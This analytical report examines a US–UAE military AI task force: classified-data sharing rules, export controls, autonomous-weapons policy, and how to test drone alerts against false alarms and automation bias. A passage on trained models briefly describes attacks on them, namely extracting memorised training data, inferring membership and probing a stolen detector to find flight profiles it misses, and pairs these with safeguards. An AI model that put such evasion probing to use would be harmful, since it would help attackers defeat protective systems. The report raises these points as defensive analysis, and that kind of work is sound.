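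Other bilateral projects covered different subjects. A photo caption on CENTCOM's website dates the first American-Saudi demonstration in the Red Sands counter-drone programme to 2023, and the two countries had held their fourth round of experiments by September 2025. The US Army also signed a research agreement with Estonia that was to run until 30 September 2023, according to the Army's *US Army, Estonia sign historic agreement for collaborative research in cyber defense*. Robert Kimball, a senior scientist at the Army centre involved, expected to learn a good deal from Estonia's experience of cyber defence. The argument for working with the UAE is similar, in that a small country has knowledge the Americans lack, but the Estonian agreement covered cyber research and did not set up an AI team.

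The claim seems to hold in a narrow sense, since no earlier American task force is known to have had exactly two member countries and focused mainly on military AI. Each of these conditions makes it easier to be first, though, because it rules out some earlier units. Sixteen days later, CENTCOM also applied the label "first-ever" to Falcon Strike, its multinational attack drone unit, which suggests that it uses the label freely. Being first also means that the staff in Abu Dhabi will have no earlier unit of the same kind whose agreements and procedures they can copy.

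### How useful it is likely to be

The official case for the unit is speed. Cooper said that the two countries shared a commitment to AI that would "foster innovation at speed and scale", and Hawkins said that the newest tools would help CENTCOM in a region where conditions change quickly. Neither named a tool that the two militaries could build faster together than apart. UAE Preferred gave a more political reason to welcome the unit: it "signals that the US views the UAE as a trusted military AI partner".

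The former senior defence official suspected that the announcement might be mostly a signal. The official told DefenseScoop that CENTCOM's description of the work was "unusually broad", and that the announcement could be either "a splash" or the start of a relationship that produced working tools on a large scale. The official thought AI partnerships could help the US military, especially with a country under daily threat from Iran, but had many unanswered questions about classified information and secure networks. The official called it "a good idea in principle", with its practical value still to be seen. This is one anonymous former official's opinion, but anyone can see the grounds for these doubts in what the release omits.

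The timing partly supports the suspicion. CENTCOM announced the unit before the memorandum was ready, and on the same day it announced joint strikes with Saudi Arabia. Two statements in one day about military work with Gulf partners would have been a useful message to Iran. They may also have reassured the Emiratis, who were under attack, and helped the administration against critics of its export decision earlier that month. None of this proves motive. CENTCOM also announced Falcon Strike before it had named any partners, so early publicity may just be how the command works under Cooper.

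An announcement meant as a signal can still lead to a working unit. Scorpion Strike also began with a proud announcement and quickly got results, but it already had its drones. Talon Synapse had no announced product, and in July its two governments were still settling the terms.

AGSI is more hopeful about the unit's military role. It describes a system in which uncrewed craft such as those of Task Force 59 collect large amounts of data, AI processes it, and satellites carry the results and provide navigation. In AGSI's account, Talon Synapse would strengthen the AI part of this system, which is meant to support crewed ships and aircraft rather than replace them. This is a sensible description of how the parts could fit together and what the unit might be for. But nothing public shows that Talon Synapse has access to Task Force 59's data or to American military satellites, so the analysis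 can't be used to predict how well the unit will perform.

The same analysis compares the task force's size with that of Space Forces Central, the part of the US Space Force that supports CENTCOM. Space Forces Central has only about 28 specialists, yet it helps to provide missile warnings, communications and navigation across the region, so a small staff can matter. However, those specialists rely on satellites and ground stations that the United States has spent decades building. The 20 people in Abu Dhabi would need similar support, such as access to Maven or to Emirati databases. Without it, they would be a small software office in a field where both governments already have much larger suppliers.

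Talon Synapse's broad assignment may be a bigger handicap than the size of its team. The Army's Task Force 39 had the same problem. Talon Synapse has three areas of work, which need different data and serve different customers. If its 20 people are divided evenly, each area gets six or seven, including anyone who maintains the computers.

The unit would have a better chance of success if it started with one customer. For example, it could build a program that warns the guards of a single Emirati desalination plant about drones. This would be a modest product for something billed as historic, but the guards could tell the team within weeks how often it raised false alarms, and if it worked, the engineers could take it to the next plant. The program could also start with the plant's own cameras and radar, so the Americans would not have to release secret intelligence before work began.

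## What the two militaries must settle to share data and AI tools

The former senior defence official who doubted Talon Synapse's practical value told DefenseScoop that the biggest questions were about classified information: what the two sides can share, at what level, who approves it, which networks they will use, and what will protect those networks from Iranian hackers. CENTCOM has not answered these questions publicly, but American rules on sharing with foreign governments cover much of this. Under those rules, the team of 20 has a lot to arrange before an Emirati engineer can open an American file.

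Most of the difficulty is administrative. Bill Streilein, the chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI office, said in June 2024 that classification was still a barrier to sharing data with foreign partners, and that this was "not so much a technical challenge" (Vergun 2024, *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging*).

### Classification levels and release markings

The United States classifies information at three levels. Officials mark a document Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The government also limits who may receive controlled unclassified information, which might include a plan of a power station's alarm system.

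Whether a foreigner may read a document depends on its release marking as well as its classification level. A document marked SECRET//NOFORN is closed to all foreign nationals, while one marked SECRET//REL TO USA, ARE is open to cleared Americans and Emiratis who need it (ARE is the country code for the UAE). Analysts often write two versions of a report. The full version might quote an intercepted phone call, while the short one might only warn of a likely drone launch from a particular district before dawn. The short version lets the Emiratis act on the warning without learning whose phone the Americans were monitoring.

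American rules also protect Emirati secrets. *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency manual, which is mainly for arms sales, requires American officials to honour another government's classification of information it provides in confidence. They can't change that classification without written consent. CENTCOM would probably also need Emirati permission to give Israel the UAE's radar recordings, for instance.

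The nationality of staff on the Emirati side of the team could complicate data sharing. Many workers in the UAE are foreign, so an Emirati agency may well employ, say, an Indian data engineer. American permission to share a file with the Emirati government would not automatically cover that engineer.

### Who can approve a release

The main American rulebook is the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), which sorts classified military information into eight categories, such as applied research, combined operations and military intelligence. For most partner governments, it sets the highest classification level that officials may release in each category. A country might be eligible for Secret information about combined operations but only Confidential military intelligence. The UAE's levels are not public.

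According to DSCA, officials decide case by case whether to release information, even to an eligible partner, and each release must have a clearly defined benefit to the United States. The disclosure officer for the organisation that produced the information has to agree. The official with authority over the information's classification must also consent in writing, unless it is already marked for release to that country.

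Cooper's staff can therefore probably clear a report that CENTCOM wrote, but a satellite image or an intercepted call from another agency needs that agency's consent. Some intelligence needs approval from outside the Pentagon. If a release would break the policy, an interagency committee can usually grant an exception, but only the secretary of defense or his deputy can grant one alone.

A team that works together every day can't send each file through this process. The practical solution is a delegation letter, in which a headquarters states in advance what a subordinate may release. For example, a letter for Talon Synapse could allow an American officer in Abu Dhabi to share drone tracks classified up to Secret, but not the details of the sensors that produced them.

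Conversations and demonstrations can also disclose classified information. If an Emirati colleague sees a secret map on an American's screen, that is a disclosure even if nobody sends a file. A shared office would need rules about who sits where and who can see which screens.

Under the same manual, officials must get authorisation before they make a foreign government a proposal that will eventually lead to the release of classified information, and they must say explicitly that the United States has not yet committed to releasing it. If CENTCOM followed the authorisation rule, then by July either disclosure officials had approved the outline of some classified work or the plan did not yet include any, and CENTCOM's press release is consistent with both.

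### The agreements between the two countries

Before sharing classified military information, the United States normally signs a general security agreement with the other government, often called a GSOMIA (General Security of Military Information Agreement). The recipient typically promises to protect the information about as well as the United States does, use it only for the agreed purpose and not pass it to a third country without consent. A separate agreement, the CISMOA (Communications and Interoperability Security Memorandum of Agreement), covers American encryption equipment and secure communications. The combatant commander negotiates and signs the CISMOA after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff delegates the authority.

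It is unclear whether the UAE has signed either. The agreements that the two governments have publicised are mostly about other matters:

- The Defense Cooperation Agreement of 2019 sets "the magnitude and conditions" of the American military presence, as the Pentagon put it in Ahram Online's *US, UAE strike new defense accord*. Tahnoon, already national security adviser, announced that it had come into force together with his American counterpart, John Bolton, in the White House's *Joint Statement*.
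- A technical arrangement that the two defence ministries signed in October 2024 creates "frameworks for military cooperation", according to the UAE Ministry of Defence's *Signing of Technical Arrangement Agreement Between the UAE and the United States* (2024). That is too vague to show whether it covers classified data.
- A technology security plan, signed at an earlier round of the Joint Military Dialogue, provides for American guidance on protecting sensitive military technology, according to GovConExec's *US, UAE Sign Technological Security Agreement at Annual Military Dialogue*. This is the most relevant of the three, but protecting technology is only a condition for receiving secrets, and the plan doesn't by itself authorise anyone to share them.

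The two countries very likely have some agreement on classified information. The UAE operates THAAD, an American missile defence system, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration has notified Congress of about $8.6 billion in possible arms sales to the country since February 2026. Pentagon rules require security terms to be in place before officials discuss classified information with a buyer. But those terms can apply to a single weapon, and an agreement about THAAD would not let an Emirati engineer read American intelligence reports.

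If no general agreement exists, the parties can put the security terms in the memorandum for a joint project. The memorandum that Hawkins said the two sides were finalising in July may therefore allow classified work to begin.

The memorandum's legal form also affects whether outsiders will learn what is in it. The State Department must report all international agreements to Congress, along with non-binding documents that meet certain tests, according to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026). The law exempts non-binding documents made under the Defense Department's own authorities, so a non-binding memorandum might never reach Congress. A binding one should, though perhaps late, since GAO found that the State Department needed to make its reports more timely and complete.

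### Networks and protection from Iran

The American military keeps most of its Secret files on a network closed to foreigners, so it builds other networks for work with partners. CENTCOM ran 12 of these in August 2022, according to *Collaborative Partner Environment (CPE)* (Kortabani, 2022), a briefing by an Army major on the command's staff. Some linked the United States with one country, and others with several. An officer who worked with three groups of partners might have three accounts and need to copy the same report between them.

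CENTCOM planned to replace these networks with a single environment in which each file would carry a tag stating who could open it. When a user asked for a file, the software would compare the tag with the user's nationality and permissions, so an Emirati and a Briton could search the same system and get different results. Users were to move first, then data, and finally the networks and applications. In 2022 a connection to a similar British system was still labelled "Test Data Only". The briefing is more than four years old, so the number of networks may have fallen since. It does not show whether the UAE had one.

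Moving data from an American-only network to a partner network requires a cross-domain device, a hardware and software filter that blocks unauthorised messages and malicious files. Before the United States can supply such a device to a partner, the National Security Agency (NSA) must certify it and approve the transfer. Partner networks for releasable Secret information can exchange data without a cross-domain device if other protections are in place, because a 2020 Pentagon memo clarified that all networks for such information belong to the same security domain.

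These filters and tags, along with encryption, are part of the answer to the official's question about Iranian hackers. But supplying American encryption equipment to a country outside NATO takes time. CENTCOM must first show that it needs to communicate securely with that country, since a partner's wish for compatible equipment is not enough. American officials then need one approval to discuss the equipment in detail and another to hand over a specific quantity. The partner must also arrange a dedicated secure facility, staffed by two custodians with American accreditation.

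A secure network can still receive false data from a weak one. If hackers broke into a computer at an Emirati radar site, they could add false tracks that resembled birds but moved like drones. A model later trained on these recordings might learn to ignore real drones. The United States has worked with the Emiratis on related weaknesses. In 2023 DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, took part in an assessment of critical assets in the UAE. No public source connects that work with Talon Synapse, whose own protections are unknown. The team would also need a backup elsewhere because Iran attacked data centres during the war.

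### What a trained model can reveal

An American officer can delete a paragraph from a report before an Emirati officer reads it, but information is harder to remove from an AI model trained on that report. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit the examples, and the weights can retain traces of those examples. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found hundreds of passages copied word for word from its training data. A model trained on secret reports could similarly repeat a name or location to someone not allowed to read those reports.

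Image and radar models don't usually produce text, but they can still reveal what they were trained on. They tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. Someone who suspects that the Americans photographed a certain base could run a similar picture through the model and check whether the confidence score is unusually high. A high score would be a clue but not proof, because a very clear picture can also score highly.

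For a drone detector, the greater danger is that an enemy gets a copy and works out how to evade it. Without recovering any training data, Iranian engineers could run thousands of simulated flights through the model to find a speed and height at which it usually fails to raise an alert.

One safeguard is to keep the weights on a guarded server and limit how many questions users can send it. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon. Adding or removing one recording can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most *e* to the power of epsilon, where *e* is about 2.718. With an epsilon of 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 11%, so an outsider learns very little about any single recording.

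This is less helpful for a secret radar, which might supply 100 recordings instead of one. The limit for all 100 together is then *e* to the power of 10, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. Adding more noise would restore the protection but make the detector less accurate. The simplest safeguard is to train a shared model only on data that both countries are already willing to share.

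Electronic warfare offers a precedent. A fighter jet's radar warning receiver contains a library of enemy radar signals, much of it based on American intelligence. According to DSCA, the United States can give the buyer data to build its own library, or keep the data and build the library for the buyer at an American facility. The buyer can also use its own measurements. Talon Synapse could handle AI models the same way. The Emiratis would then choose between an American-built model and one trained on Emirati data, partly by weighing performance against independence.

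### Who owns a jointly trained model

If the UAE supplies radar recordings and the United States supplies the software and engineers, neither can withdraw its contribution from the finished model. Reliably removing the Emirati data would require training the model again without it. Before training starts, the memorandum or a later agreement therefore has to settle questions such as who may copy the model's weights, whether either country may retrain them for another purpose, and who keeps them if the partnership ends.

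Sharing with third countries is the most sensitive matter. CENTCOM would want to take a good drone detector to Bahrain or Kuwait, which face the same threat. The UAE might not want its neighbours to have a model that reflects its radar coverage. American rules give the UAE some support, because information that the United States produces under a joint arrangement can count as foreign government information if the arrangement requires confidentiality. The UAE might also want to let an Emirati company sell a version of the model, which the United States would probably want to veto.

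A company may also own part of the product. If the team adapts a commercial model, the model's licence could prohibit certain military uses or copying the weights to a foreign government's computers. The two militaries can't override that licence by agreeing between themselves.

### Arms export rules for software and advice

The UAE's new export status made it easier to buy AI chips, but software designed for weapons and expert help with it can fall under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These rules cover technical data, such as plans and instructions for developing or modifying military equipment, software directly related to that equipment, and help that Americans give foreigners with it.

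If an American contractor in Abu Dhabi teaches a class on how neural networks recognise images, she is sharing general engineering knowledge, which US arms export rules do not control. If she then helps Emirati officers adjust a model so that a missile battery can use its output, the rules probably do apply, and her company would normally need a technical assistance agreement approved by the State Department. An exemption covers training in the operation and basic maintenance of equipment the UAE has lawfully received, but rebuilding the software would go well beyond that.

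Translation software and a detector for civilian guards are less likely to need State Department approval, although Commerce Department rules may still apply. American officials can also use some exemptions that contractors can't use on their own, and a disclosure officer has the authority to apply some of them. The mix of troops, civil servants and contractors, which CENTCOM has not disclosed, will therefore affect how quickly the team can work.

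Updates to a shared AI model may need another review. In April 2026, the Department of Defense's *Report of Enhancement or Upgrade of Sensitivity of Technology or Capability* (2026) informed Congress of a change to an arms sale to the UAE first notified in 2015. That procedure applies to large arms sales, not to every software project, but a model that changes each month could raise the same problem much more often. The team would need to agree which updates are routine and which require new approval.

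### A hypothetical drone alert

In this invented example, an Emirati coastal radar detects a small object heading for a desalination plant. A model the two countries built together identifies it as a probable drone, and both forces see the alert. The table assumes that the United States has classified some of its own data and that the memorandum covers joint products.

| Step | Data | Owner | Permission needed |
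|---|---|---|---|
| The team trains the model in advance | Old Emirati radar tracks and American recordings of drones | Each country owns what it supplied | Consent from both to use the data for training; US disclosure approval; possibly State Department approval for a contractor's help |
| The radar detects the object | Position, height and speed | UAE | None, while the data stays in Emirati hands |
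| The track reaches the model | A copy of the track | UAE | Emirati consent if the model runs on an American computer; US approval to release the model if it runs on an Emirati one |
| The model identifies a probable drone | The alert and its score | Whoever the memorandum names | Agreement that both forces may see and use alerts |
| An American analyst confirms the launch | A satellite or intercept report | The US agency that collected it | That agency's consent, or advance authority to share a short version |
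| The forces and the plant's guards get a warning | Direction and expected arrival time | Both countries | Advance permission to give civilians an unclassified version |
| The team saves the event to improve the model | The track, the alert and what the object turned out to be | Several owners | Consent to use operational data for training |

A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in five minutes. If the radar first detects it at that distance, the team won't have time to find a disclosure officer. The team must therefore get permission to share alerts in advance, and the alerts must have a fixed format so that the software can't include secret details by mistake.

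The radar's origin could also affect what the two militaries can share. In March 2026 the administration notified Congress of a possible $2.1 billion sale to the UAE of a system for detecting and defeating small drones, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the radar came from this system, the UAE would own the tracks, but the United States could restrict access to the radar's technical details. The UAE also hosts Israeli soldiers who operate at least one Iron Dome battery. If their radar supplied the track, Israel might also have to consent to sharing it.

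### Three ways to work together

The easiest option is to do only unclassified work. The team could use commercial computers and data from plant cameras or ships' public broadcasts, and civilian guards could use the results without security clearances. Task Force 59 began similarly, with unclassified boats. CENTCOM has also worked with partners online. Unipath reported in 2015 that CENTCOM's communications chief wanted to run joint cyber workshops through the All Partner Access Network, a web platform for such collaboration.

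Sharing only unclassified data would leave out most of the intelligence that each side values in the other. Unclassified data can also be harmful when combined. A year of camera fault logs from every plant could show an attacker which fences nobody watches, even though one camera's log reveals little. American rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts when the combination reveals something new.

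A shared Secret network would be far more useful for intelligence. An Emirati analyst could see an American target file, notice that the building had become a school, and correct the file while an American colleague watched. Both would know what evidence the other had used. This option also takes the most preparation, because the two militaries would need security agreements, cleared staff, protected rooms and approved encryption before work starts. A spy or hacker who got into either side's account could reach material from both countries. The Americans would worry about leaks to China, and the Emiratis might not like keeping their secrets on a network that Washington could switch off.

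The two militaries could also keep separate systems and exchange only results, such as "probable drone, heading north". Each would keep its raw data and could continue to use its system if relations worsened. A breach on one side would expose less of the other's information. American and Gulf forces already do something similar in Qatar, where an air defence cell's job includes sharing threat warnings, according to the Department of War. Gulf countries have also discussed linking their sensors in a common early-warning system (Unipath, 2026).

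Exchanging results makes mistakes harder to find. An American who receives an Emirati alert can't tell whether the model detected a drone or misclassified a flock of birds. Also, if the Emiratis send the Americans a tip and an American system returns it as an alert, the Emiratis may think that two sensors have detected the drone when only one has. Each alert should therefore carry a label that identifies the sensor it came from, even if the label gives no details about that sensor.

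Exchanging results is probably the best choice for the desalination plant, since the guards need a quick warning, not the evidence behind it. The team could build the first version of the detector from unclassified data, and each country could then improve its own copy at home with secret recordings. The two copies would gradually diverge, so the team would have to compare them regularly. Joint intelligence analysis would eventually need a shared Secret network, at least for selected files.

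No official has said which arrangement the two governments chose. The phrase "Secret U.S.-UAE level" in DefenseScoop comes from a question the former official asked, not from a report of a decision. CENTCOM wants cybersecurity specialists, but all three arrangements need them. The memorandum was unsigned in July, which shows that terms remained open, but even an unclassified project would need terms on costs and ownership.

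## Rules and tests for the AI tools the task force may field

Once the two militaries can share data, someone has to decide when a tool is good enough for analysts and guards to rely on. The best-known American rule on military AI covers weapons, so it is of little use in judging the tools CENTCOM has announced, which only inform people.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

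The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a "human in the loop", as *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out before the 2023 revision. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

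The directive does not cover software outside a weapon system, so whether it applies to a drone detector depends on how the detector is used. If engineers connect the detector to a missile battery to pick out targets for the operator, it becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's testing requirements apply. Those requirements do not apply if the detector only sends a message to a guard's phone.

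| Tool | Does the directive apply? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Translation software for analysts | No | None |
| Drone warning for a plant's guards | No | None |
| Separate software that proposes strike targets to an officer | Not as officials usually read it | None |
| Target detector built into a missile battery, where an operator chooses the target | Yes, as semi-autonomous | Usually exempt |
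| Gun that fires at incoming drones unless its operator stops it | Yes | Exempt if it defends a staffed site against sudden or mass attacks |
| Attack drone that chooses its own target | Yes | Required |

The exemption for staffed sites could matter most in the Gulf. An automatic gun at a power station might need no senior review, even though it could shoot down a civilian aircraft by mistake.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons should cover software that can select targets and direct an attack without a human, as well as drones and missiles. That change alone would not cover a program that only makes suggestions to an officer. But they also write that the directive should apply to any AI agent whose actions can lead to a death, which might include such a program. This matters because the task force's "intelligence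 support" could include finding targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller change, with tighter definitions of terms that people often confuse.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). As of early December, no new version is known to be public, though the department may have issued one without announcing it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could put American troops, allies and partners at risk, and asked how the department would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or left less room for human judgement. A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but its vote alone doesn't make them law (Arms Control Association,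 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

Outsiders would struggle to check how the Pentagon applies any new version of its autonomous weapons policy. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through review under the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### The push for speed and the state of testing

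Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 applies directly to CENTCOM. In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he told every combatant commander to appoint an AI integration lead within 30 days. Each command also had to pick at least three projects to speed up.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. He set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's AI principles are policies rather than statutes, so the board might be able to waive parts of them. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

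The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. This could help an analyst who needs better Persian translation. But a new model can make different mistakes from the old one, so a team that changes models every few months has to repeat its tests each time.

Trump's June memorandum is more favourable to testing. It requires "rigorous" security and performance checks and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, which they may keep classified. At the same time, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. The guidance had set minimum safeguards for some high-impact uses of AI, including uses other than weapons. Its repeal may affect Talon Synapse more than any change to the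 weapons directive.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of major weapons, from 94 staff to 46. That office would probably never have tested a small team's software. The Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the Pentagon apply its AI principles, does more relevant work, but it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

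The Pentagon's 2020 principles call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and a 2021 memorandum added six "tenets" on matters such as oversight and staff training. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, cites Pentagon officials as saying the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. NPR reports that most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding.

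Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. But the three who didn't know about monitoring are a worrying sign for the task force, whose models would have to keep up with changing Iranian tactics. GAO recommended more staff and clearer responsibilities. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October.

### Limits set by AI companies

If the team adapts a commercial model, the supplier's terms could also restrict its use. Hegseth's strategy gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to its AI contracts. That wording would let the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's policy prohibits.

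Anthropic refused such terms for its model Claude because it wanted to keep limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. Neither ruling decided whether the government had acted lawfully, and the position may have changed since the spring.

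Neither of Anthropic's two limits would obviously rule out a translation program or a drone-warning system. The dispute matters more for what it showed about depending on a supplier. In June Trump ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces rely on. He also barred companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

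These contract terms protect the American government as a customer. Emirati forces that buy the same model would have their own contract, and the supplier could set narrower terms or withdraw the service. The task force's Emirati members could then lose a tool that its American members were still using.

### Emirati policy and international commitments

The UAE has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In 2024 its government issued a charter for AI with 12 principles, including safety, human oversight and respect for treaties. The charter is general and contains no test standards for military software. The Emirati armed forces may have internal rules, but outsiders can't compare them with the American ones.

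In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it commit to testing AI across its intended uses and training the people who rely on it. As of late November 2024, the US list of 58 endorsing states included Bahrain but not the UAE.

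The text of the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, had less support. About 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and the United States did not. Press reports named Britain, France, Germany and South Korea among the supporters but did not mention the UAE, so whether it endorsed the text is unconfirmed.

In November 2023, the United States voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, and the UAE abstained. Two years later, the United States voted against a similar resolution. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI with American support. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, so the UAE did not oppose it. None of these resolutions is binding.

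The law of war binds both countries whether or not a commander uses AI. Forces must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions, such as checking what a target is. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An officer who receives a target suggestion from software still has these duties, so outdated records like those on the school in Minab are a legal problem as well as a technical one.

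The UAE is a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. A warning system for guards would probably not count as a weapon under either the protocol or the US policy.

### How to test an alert system

A company may advertise a drone detector as "99% accurate", but that figure says little about how many of its alerts are real. Suppose a hypothetical coastal network records 20,000 tracks a day, mostly birds, boats and ordinary aircraft, and ten of them are hostile drones. The detector catches 99% of the drones, which gives about ten true alerts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,990 tracks, which gives about 200 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

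9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 199.9) ≈ 0.047, or about 1 in 21.

If engineers reduced the share of wrongly flagged tracks to 0.1%, the detector would raise only about 20 false alerts, and about 1 in 3 of all its alerts would be real. Catching every drone instead of 99% of them would barely change either result. At two minutes an alert, the guards would spend seven hours a day on checks with the original detector and one hour with the improved one.

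The number of attacks also affects the result:

| Hostile tracks among 20,000 | Harmless tracks wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 200 | None |
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 200 | 1 in 21 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 1 in 3 |
| 500 | 1% | 495 | 195 | About 7 in 10 |

Guards who learn on quiet days that nearly every alert is false could therefore be slow to react during a large raid, when most alerts are real.

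A second program that checks each alert with a camera can filter out false alerts. Suppose it confirms 95% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. On the day with ten drones and the first detector, about nine true and ten false alerts would remain, so nearly half would be real. But the camera program would also reject one real drone every two days. The calculation assumes that the two programs make unrelated mistakes, which may not hold in fog or darkness.

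Engineers usually begin by testing a detector on recordings kept out of its training data. For a fair test, these should come from different days and sites than the training recordings, or the detector may score well just by recognising the local birds. Next, engineers can run it alongside the existing system without showing guards its alerts, and compare those alerts with what happened. They also fly their own drones past the radar, because too few attacks may occur during this trial.

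Testing a drone detector can take many flights. If the detector caught only 99% of drones, its chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% at 299 flights. A team that wants to be 95% confident of a catch rate above 99% therefore needs about 300 flights without a miss. At ten hostile tracks a day, collecting that many from real attacks would take a month. 300 flights by one model of drone in clear weather would also show little about how well the detector catches another model in a sandstorm.

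### Whether people trust alerts too much

Testing the software alone doesn't show how well people will use it. They may follow its advice too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

In two experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affects people's decisions about whether to fire. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or allies, then one of the pictures without its mark, and had to decide which it was and whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was actually random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in roughly two-thirds of cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time.

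That is a big effect, but the task made it hard to resist the robot because participants had to rely on their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second and couldn't look at again. A guard who can turn a camera towards the object should do better, but one with ten seconds to decide at night would be in much the same position as the participants.

Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. For a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make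 guards overconfident in the software.

Wrong AI advice can also mislead trained professionals. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. All had taken a course in AI. Those who received correct advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%. Diagnosis is very different from air defence, but the doctors' expertise and AI training did not fully protect them from the errors.

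The military has seen the same problem in combat. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing two British airmen and an American pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software.

Too many false alerts could instead teach people to ignore the system. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) found little sign that controllers had stopped responding in a study of almost 500 collision alerts at American air traffic control centres, nearly half of them false. Guards might be more likely to ignore alerts if there were 20 false ones for every true one. The team should therefore test guards and software together, with some deliberately wrong alerts.

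### The case for fielding early

The main argument for speed is that a tool can't protect anyone until it is fielded. If guards noticed six of every ten hostile drones by themselves and would notice nine with a mediocre detector, a 60-day test at ten drones a day would mean 180 fewer warnings. Even one missed warning can matter, as it did when the Iranian drone hit the command post in Kuwait undetected.

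Hegseth made the same case for counter-drone equipment in the autumn. A spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

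Engineers also learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers, and grew as units asked for more. CSIS contrasts this with American programmes that start from a grand design and take years to reach users. Bondar and Mande warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every engagement. But they want the United States to experiment in its own exercises and systematically evaluate where the software fails, so their argument gives little support for skipping tests.

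The case for slower testing is strongest where a mistake can kill. A false drone warning wastes two minutes of a guard's time, but a wrong target suggestion can lead to a strike on civilians. Errors in intelligence are also harder to notice, because an analyst may never find out that a report was wrong, while a guard soon learns whether there was a drone. People may therefore rely on a flawed tool every day for months without noticing its errors.

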